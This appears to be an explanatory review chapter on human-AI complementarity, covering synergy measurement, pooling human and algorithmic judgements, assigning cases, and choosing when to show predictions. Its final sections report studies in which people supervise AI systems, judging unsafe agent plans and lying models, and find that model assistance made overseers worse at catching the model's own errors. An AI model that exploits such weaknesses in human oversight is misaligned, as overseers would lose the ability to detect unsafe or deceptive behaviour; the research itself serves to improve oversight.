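Baek and colleagues point out that human-AI pairs can beat both people and the AI on average even when no single pair shows synergy. Suppose half of a group would score 60 alone, the other half would score 40, and the AI scores 50. If the weaker half copy the AI and the stronger half ignore it, the group averages 55, five points more than either people or the AI average alone, but no pair scores higher than its better member. The meta-analysis also compares averages, so some of its positive results may have arisen this way. An employer would still benefit, but could do just as well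 by letting the AI replace the weaker half.

To find out whether this explained their result, Baek and colleagues compared the distributions of scores, because nobody can observe how each participant would have done on the same product without the language model. Suppose the better of a person's own score and the AI's would be below a certain level for 70 percent of people, but only 40 percent score below that level when they work with the AI. Then at least 30 percent must have done better with the AI than either would have done alone. By this method, at least 60, 30 and 36 percent of participants achieved synergy individually on the three products.

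These are minimum figures, and they leave out how much the other participants may have lost. The average individual gain was clearly positive for only one product. The estimate was slightly negative for the blazers, on which the language model did well by itself.

### What a much stronger AI does to the comparison

Vaccaro and colleagues found that average synergy rose from −0.56 in 2020 and −0.47 in 2021 to 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in 2023, even as AI improved. They suggest that researchers may have become better at designing experiments that bring out synergy. The later averages are uncertain and come from tasks on which the AI was often not far ahead of people.

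An AI that is far more accurate than the person leaves much less room for synergy. Suppose a diagnostic system is right in 83 of 100 very hard cases, and a physician working alone is right in 36. If their errors are unrelated, only the physician is right in about 6 cases, and only the system is right in about 53. A physician who preferred her own diagnosis in all of these cases would be right only about one time in ten.

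To improve on the system, she would have to recognise some of the 6 while overruling it in fewer of the 53. If physicians tend to get the same cases wrong as the system, there would be fewer than 6 for her to find. Private information, such as what she learns by talking to the patient, could increase that number.

Augmentation, by contrast, would be easy. If she settled those 59 disagreements by tossing a coin, her accuracy would rise from 36 to about 60 percent, still far below the system's 83. As AI improves, experiments may therefore show larger gains over people alone and larger losses against the AI alone, even if people use its advice as they do now.

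## Combining, delegating and withholding predictions

A hospital can set a rule for using an algorithm's predictions instead of leaving the doctor to weigh each one herself. It can record her judgement and the algorithm's separately and combine them by formula, ask her only for facts the algorithm lacks, divide the patients between the two, or show her some predictions and hide others. Working out the rule usually requires past cases for which the hospital knows the doctor's answer, the algorithm's answer and the truth.

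### Pooling two judgements by formula

In the running example, the doctor judges each patient without seeing the prediction, and the hospital treats those who have both a yes from her and a favourable marker. This rule gets the full 880 of 1,000 patients right, but someone has to know that the drug works only if both signs are favourable. For most decisions nobody knows such a rule, so researchers estimate one from data.

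In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, oven and boat, and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks from the 2010s sorted the same photographs and gave a probability for each category.

In the researchers' statistical model, the person and the network each have a hidden score for every category, and the true category tends to score higher than the others. The person's scores are correlated with the network's because some photographs mislead both. The model uses photographs with known answers to estimate how well the person and the network each separate the true category from the rest, how strongly their scores are correlated, and how high a person's score must be before she reports medium or high confidence. For a new photograph,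 it infers the most likely category from her answer, her confidence and the network's probabilities.

The correlation determines how much a second opinion is worth. If two equally good judges each separate the true category from the rest with strength $s$, and their scores have correlation $\rho$, the best combination of the two has strength

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network and about 0.7 between two people. A person who gets a second opinion from an equally good network therefore gains about 20 percent in strength, compared with 8 percent from another person.

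Steyvers and colleagues test whether a person paired with a network beats both a pair of people and a pair of networks. This comparison differs from synergy, and it is useful for a hospital that could hire a second doctor or buy a second algorithm instead of using one of each. Mixed pairs won only when the person and the network had similar ability. By the paper's formula, with correlations that roughly match its data, the weaker member needs at least 72 to 79 percent of the stronger one's strength for the mixed pair to win. If the person's and the network's scores were uncorrelated, 41 to 48 percent would be enough.

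Confidence ratings made the combined predictions considerably more accurate. For the most distorted photographs, a formula that used only the categories chosen by the person and the network was right 63.6 percent of the time. Adding the person's confidence raised this to 68.6 percent, and adding the network's probabilities as well raised it to 72.2 percent. Also correcting for the categories that each tended to confuse raised it to 74.8 percent.

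*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) gives two conditions under which people and language models can do better together than alone. Their confidence must be calibrated, meaning that they are right more often when they are more confident, and they must make different errors. These conditions make a gain possible, but they don't determine whose judgment to follow when the two disagree.

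### Why good probabilities are not enough

Suppose two hospitals each have a doctor and an algorithm that estimate the chance of a disease. All four are strictly calibrated, meaning that 80 percent of the patients to whom each gives an 80 percent chance have the disease, and 30 percent of those to whom each gives a 30 percent chance have it.

| Doctor's estimate | Algorithm's estimate | Patients | With the disease, hospital A | With the disease, hospital B |
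|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 400 | 330 | 370 |
| 80% | 30% | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 30% | 80% | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 30% | 30% | 400 | 80 | 120 |

In both hospitals, the doctor and the algorithm are each correct for 750 of 1,000 patients on their own. One rule is to follow the more confident of the two when they disagree, meaning the one that gives 80 percent. Averaging their estimates gives 55 percent, which leads to the same answer. Following the more confident one gives the correct answer for 790 patients in hospital A but only 710 in hospital B, fewer than the doctor or the algorithm alone.

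In hospital B, most of the patients on whom the doctor and the algorithm disagree are healthy, perhaps because an old scar sometimes looks like disease to one of them but rarely to both. The best rule in that hospital is to say no whenever they disagree, which gets 790 right in hospital B but 710 in hospital A. The doctor's and the algorithm's separate track records aren't enough to tell the two hospitals apart. That requires comparing their estimates for the same patients with what those patients turned out to have.

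Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider every fixed rule that combines calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no. They call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate party whose predictions it combines. They prove that every reliable rule always follows the same party, except when another party is certain.

The exception suggests letting the algorithm decide unless the person is sure, as the observer could be when the professor broke his leg. This works only if she is right when she is sure. In the fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), 29 percent of the statements that participants rated as certainly false were true.

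The theorem covers rules chosen without data on how the two sets of estimates are related. It does not apply to the model of Steyvers and colleagues, which learns this relationship from photographs with known answers. The theorem also concerns the number of correct decisions. If the aim is instead a probability with a small squared error, Peng and colleagues note that a simple average is never worse than the least accurate party's estimate.

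### Asking only for what the algorithm lacks

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong found that when a person knows facts an algorithm doesn't use, it helps to ask her only about those. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* examines when this matters by comparing two requests. One is for a direct forecast, and the other is for a "private information adjustment", which is how much the algorithm's forecast should change because of what only she knows. In both cases, a formula uses her answer to make the final forecast.

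Suppose that promotions and other things only the shop manager knows about typically move sales by 20 units, so the algorithm's forecast is typically off by 20. She can judge their effect with a typical error of 10. To forecast total sales, she also has to interpret the past sales figures, which adds an unrelated random error of 30. If the formula gives her answers the best possible weight, the final error falls from 20 units to 17 when she forecasts total sales, and to 9 when she estimates only how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast.

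The advantage comes from leaving out the random error she makes with data the algorithm already handles. Without that error, the two questions would work equally well. If her judgement of promotions were poor, with a typical error of 30, the final errors would be 18 and 17, so the choice of question would hardly matter. The paper proves that the gap shrinks in both cases, and its experiments with students and online workers support this.

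For this to work, the person has to know what information the algorithm uses and be able to state her own separately. Her interests also matter. A manager who dreads empty shelves, for example, might exaggerate when asked about a promotion. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky leave such systems out of their analysis partly because of this risk of exaggeration.

A person who can't separate out her own information can still contribute it through the method that Alur and colleagues applied to X-rays. The method takes her overall judgement and estimates from past outcomes how much that judgement adds among cases the algorithm can't distinguish. The researchers point out that her input could also be free text, so a doctor could submit her notes on a conversation instead of a number.

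In *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023) propose Human-Guided Learning, in which an algorithm trains on a weighted mix of human judgement and model predictions and repeatedly updates the weights. Its forecasts were more accurate than those from several established methods, including letting people adjust the algorithm's forecast, averaging the human and algorithmic forecasts, and feeding the human forecast into the model as an input. How much human judgement helped depended on how it was combined with the model's predictions.

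### Assigning each case to the person or the algorithm

Another option is to let the doctor decide some cases and the algorithm decide the rest. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) work out when this can succeed. They divide cases into kinds, such as patients with good and poor records, and assign the person and the algorithm an average error on each kind. The combined system puts a weight on the person that may differ between kinds.

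In their example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5 and are off by 0.75 grades on average, while an algorithm is off by 0.5. Half the patients are of each kind. The table shows two versions with the same averages and weights:

| | Doctors' error | Algorithm's error | Weight on doctors | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, first kind | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Version 1, second kind | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
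| Version 1, average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Version 2, first kind | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Version 2, second kind | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Version 2, average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Only the second version beats the algorithm alone, because the doctors and the algorithm differ more in where they go wrong. If $a$ and $h$ are the algorithm's and the person's errors on a kind of case, $A$ and $H$ their averages, and $w$ the weight on the person, Donahue and colleagues' condition amounts to

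$$\text{gain over the algorithm}=\mathrm{Cov}(w,\,a-h)-(H-A)\,\mathbb{E}[w]$$

The covariance is large if the system relies on the person where the algorithm is relatively weak. The second term is the loss from relying on someone who is worse on average. The gain is 0.1 - 0.125 = -0.025 in the first version, a small loss, and 0.175 - 0.125 = 0.05 in the second.

A hospital that could tell the two kinds of case apart would do better still by sending the first kind to the algorithm and the second kind to the doctors. The average error would then be 0.425 in the first version and 0.275 in the second. The hospital would also need to know how accurate the algorithm and the doctors are on each kind.

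The combined system therefore can't beat both the person and the algorithm if one of them is at least as good as the other on every kind of case, or if the weight on each prediction is the same for every kind of case. These results rest on the assumption that the combined error on each kind of case lies between the person's and the algorithm's. This assumption suits a system that picks one of two answers, but not one that averages numerical predictions, which can beat both even with fixed weights.

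The system also affects fairness. If it beats the algorithm, the doctors must have been better than the algorithm on some kind of case. Patients of that kind gain nothing from the system, and they do worse than when doctors work alone unless the system leaves them entirely to the doctors. In the second version, their error rises from 0.35 to 0.46. This would be troubling if the two kinds of patient corresponded to ethnic groups, for example, though the gap in error between them also shrinks, from 0.80 to 0.02.

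### Choosing when to show the prediction

A hospital can also choose what the person sees. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky have a method for making this choice that needs only one curve, $V(x)$, and no theory of how people think. $V(x)$ is the share of cases that people get right after they see that an AI's predicted chance of a yes is $x$.

The designer first calibrates the AI. If 70 percent of the statements with a certain raw score are true, the AI's probability for those statements becomes 70 percent. People then judge many cases after seeing this probability, and their accuracy at each probability $x$ gives $V(x)$. The AI alone is right with probability $\max\{x,1-x\}$, so it should decide wherever $V(x)$ is lower.

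For the remaining cases, whether to hide anything depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose half of them have a probability of 50 percent and half have 70 percent. The designer could tell people "60 percent" every time. This would help only if $V(0.6)$ were higher than the average of $V(0.5)$ and $V(0.7)$, so the curve would have to bulge upwards. That could happen if confident predictions made people much lazier. If the curve sags instead, people should see the exact probability. The designer can predict the accuracy of any policy by averaging $V$ over the probabilities people would see.

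To estimate the curve, 1,501 online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw a probability from GPT-4o, which had no web access in the experiment, and they could search the web themselves. When GPT-4o gave even odds, participants were right 62 percent of the time. But they were less accurate than GPT-4o whenever its probability was below 33 or above 69 percent. They spent about 40 percent less time on a statement that GPT-4o was sure was true than on one with even odds, but this wasn't enough to make the curve bulge. The researchers calculated these accuracies:

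| Policy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% |
| GPT-4o decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its help | 74.8% |
| People decide everything and see its probability | 73.5% |
| GPT-4o decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels, like a traffic light | 73.2% |
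| People decide everything without its help | 67.3% |

In tests on new participants, the predictions for all five policies that involve people were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. Most of the benefit of combining people with GPT-4o came from dividing the cases between them, because a probability near one half gives people little information. Even an optimal formula for pooling participants' stated probabilities with GPT-4o's was no more accurate than the best policy in the table.

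The method assumes that a displayed probability has the same effect on accuracy whether it is the AI's actual prediction or replaces a more informative one. Suppose a person has exactly the same information as the AI. If the AI's actual prediction is 50 percent, she is equally unsure and is right half the time. If the AI's predictions are all 0 or 100 percent but a designer displays "50 percent" for every case, she is still certain and always right. Amin and colleagues object that the assumption typically fails when the person's information overlaps with the AI's, which is the case they care most about.

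In the fact-checking experiment, people's unaided judgements overlapped only modestly with GPT-4o's, with a correlation of 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. The method's accurate predictions are therefore good evidence for it in tasks like this, but weaker evidence for it in radiology, where people and the algorithm read the same image and where hiding some of the algorithm's predictions did improve accuracy.

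The researchers can also estimate the effect of a better AI without rerunning the experiment, because the curve describes the people rather than the AI. If GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best policy would still send a substantial share of statements to people, though a much smaller one than with GPT-4o. That policy would be negligibly more accurate than letting the model decide everything.

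*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) considers information that is too costly to show every time. The best policy is to show it when the expected reduction in the person's errors exceeds a threshold. Since nobody knows this reduction in advance, the paper's method estimates how often people err with and without the information. On benchmark data sets, this method did better than always or never showing the information.

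In two user studies, the policy sometimes did better than letting people choose when to see the information, but its advantage varied between tasks. People may follow advice less when it appears automatically than when they ask for it.

### Two tests with language models

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested whether confidence can be used to decide which cases to give to people. More than 420 online participants and GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, separately answered questions that ranged from long stories and science to spotting deception. The researchers used 40 percent of the questions to calibrate both sides' confidence and set the cut-offs, then tested the resulting rules on the other 952.

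GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9 percent of these questions and the majority of participants on 49.9 percent. The best rule reached 69.3 percent, a gain of 0.4 points that could easily be due to chance. A perfect rule could have gained only about 9 points, because people were right and the model wrong on 8.9 percent of questions.

Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the questions the model was least confident about. When participants saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the model's 37.7. But their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the questions the model got right and by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

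Another method had the model split a question into parts and pass on the parts it was unsure of. This worked for questions with separable parts but not for detecting deception. For example, given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the model created subtasks about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI in the conversation was being deceptive.

In October, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) reported a larger test in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. The test had 3,957 items resembling the work of supervising AI systems, such as judging whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and took the most common answer among three people on each item.

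People were right on 62.5 percent of the items and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3 percent. Only people were right on 12.7 percent, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5 percent, so someone who always chose the correct answer when either had it would have been right on 78.0 percent. People also complemented a model better than a second model did, because the correlation between errors was 0.41 for people and a model but 0.60 for Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Steyvers and colleagues found the same pattern with photographs.

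Assistance from a model made people's errors more like the model's. Some people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons, in random order. Others worked through subtasks that Gemini had set out and mostly filled in.

| Accuracy of people | Unaided | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's candidates, all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Sonnet's candidates, items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
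| Gemini's subtasks, all items | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Gemini's subtasks, items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

The share of all items on which people could correct Sonnet fell from 12.7 percent to about 7 percent with Sonnet's candidates. Gemini's subtasks made people slightly more accurate overall but worse at catching Gemini's mistakes. People's accuracy on unsafe detailed plans fell from 89.7 percent to 81.2 percent with Sonnet's candidates and to 84.9 percent with Gemini's subtasks. These comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups of people may explain some of the changes.

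Rules for choosing between the collected answers didn't help either. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average was 0.3 points below the better of the person and the model.

Most participants in both studies were not experts in what they judged, and people with relevant knowledge might have corrected more of the models' errors. Shi and colleagues suggest having people answer before they see any advice, or showing them evidence without the model's verdict. The second approach led to more appropriate reliance in an earlier fact-checking study.

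### Why the cases that need a person are hard to find

Giving a case to a person helps only if she is right and the AI is wrong, and it does harm only if the reverse is true. If $\Omega$ is the share of cases where she would correct the AI, $R$ the share where she would spoil a right answer, and a rule gives her a fraction $t$ of the first and $f$ of the second, then

$$\text{gain over the AI alone}=t\,\Omega-f\,R$$

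For Shi and colleagues' items, $\Omega$ is 12.7 and $R$ is 15.5 percent. For Xu and colleagues' questions, $\Omega$ is 8.9 percent and the other figures imply an $R$ of about 28 percent. The table shows what rules of different quality would achieve:

| Useful corrections captured, $t$ | Right answers spoiled, $f$ | Gain, Shi and colleagues' items | Gain, Xu and colleagues' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
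| 100% | 0% | 12.7 | 8.9 |
| 80% | 20% | 7.1 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 40% | 1.4 | −5.8 |

A rule for assigning questions to a person or an AI that is only somewhat better than chance gains little when the two are about equally good, and loses a lot when the AI is much better. That is why the rules in Xu and colleagues' test gave people so few questions, keeping the AI's answer 93 to 99 percent of the time.

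The AI's confidence is a poor guide to which cases a person would judge better. It reflects how hard a case is for the AI, and many cases that are hard for the AI are also hard for people. Unaided people were right on only 37% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. When the AI is confident and wrong, a rule based on its confidence doesn't send the case to the person who could have corrected it. On the deception questions, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

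Better calibration doesn't necessarily make a model's errors easier to identify. A model that is right 65 percent of the time and reports 65 percent confidence on every item is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Shi and colleagues found that recalibrating the models' confidence brought it closer to their accuracy but didn't necessarily make it better for identifying errors.

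A rule can learn from past cases whether the person or the machine tends to be right, but it may become outdated once people receive assistance, because assistance changes which errors they make. Shi and colleagues trained some rules on past cases for a smaller model, and the gains varied across data sets.

Confidence works better when the AI's predictions are uncertain about exactly the things a person can find out. In the fact-checking experiment, people could look up what GPT-4o couldn't. In the running example, the algorithm's predictions are uncertain only for patients with a favourable marker, and those are the only patients whose routine matters.

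The broken leg is the opposite case. The actuarial table gives the professor a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema whether or not his leg is broken, so no rule based on the table's confidence would single him out, and someone has to see him first to know that his case is different.
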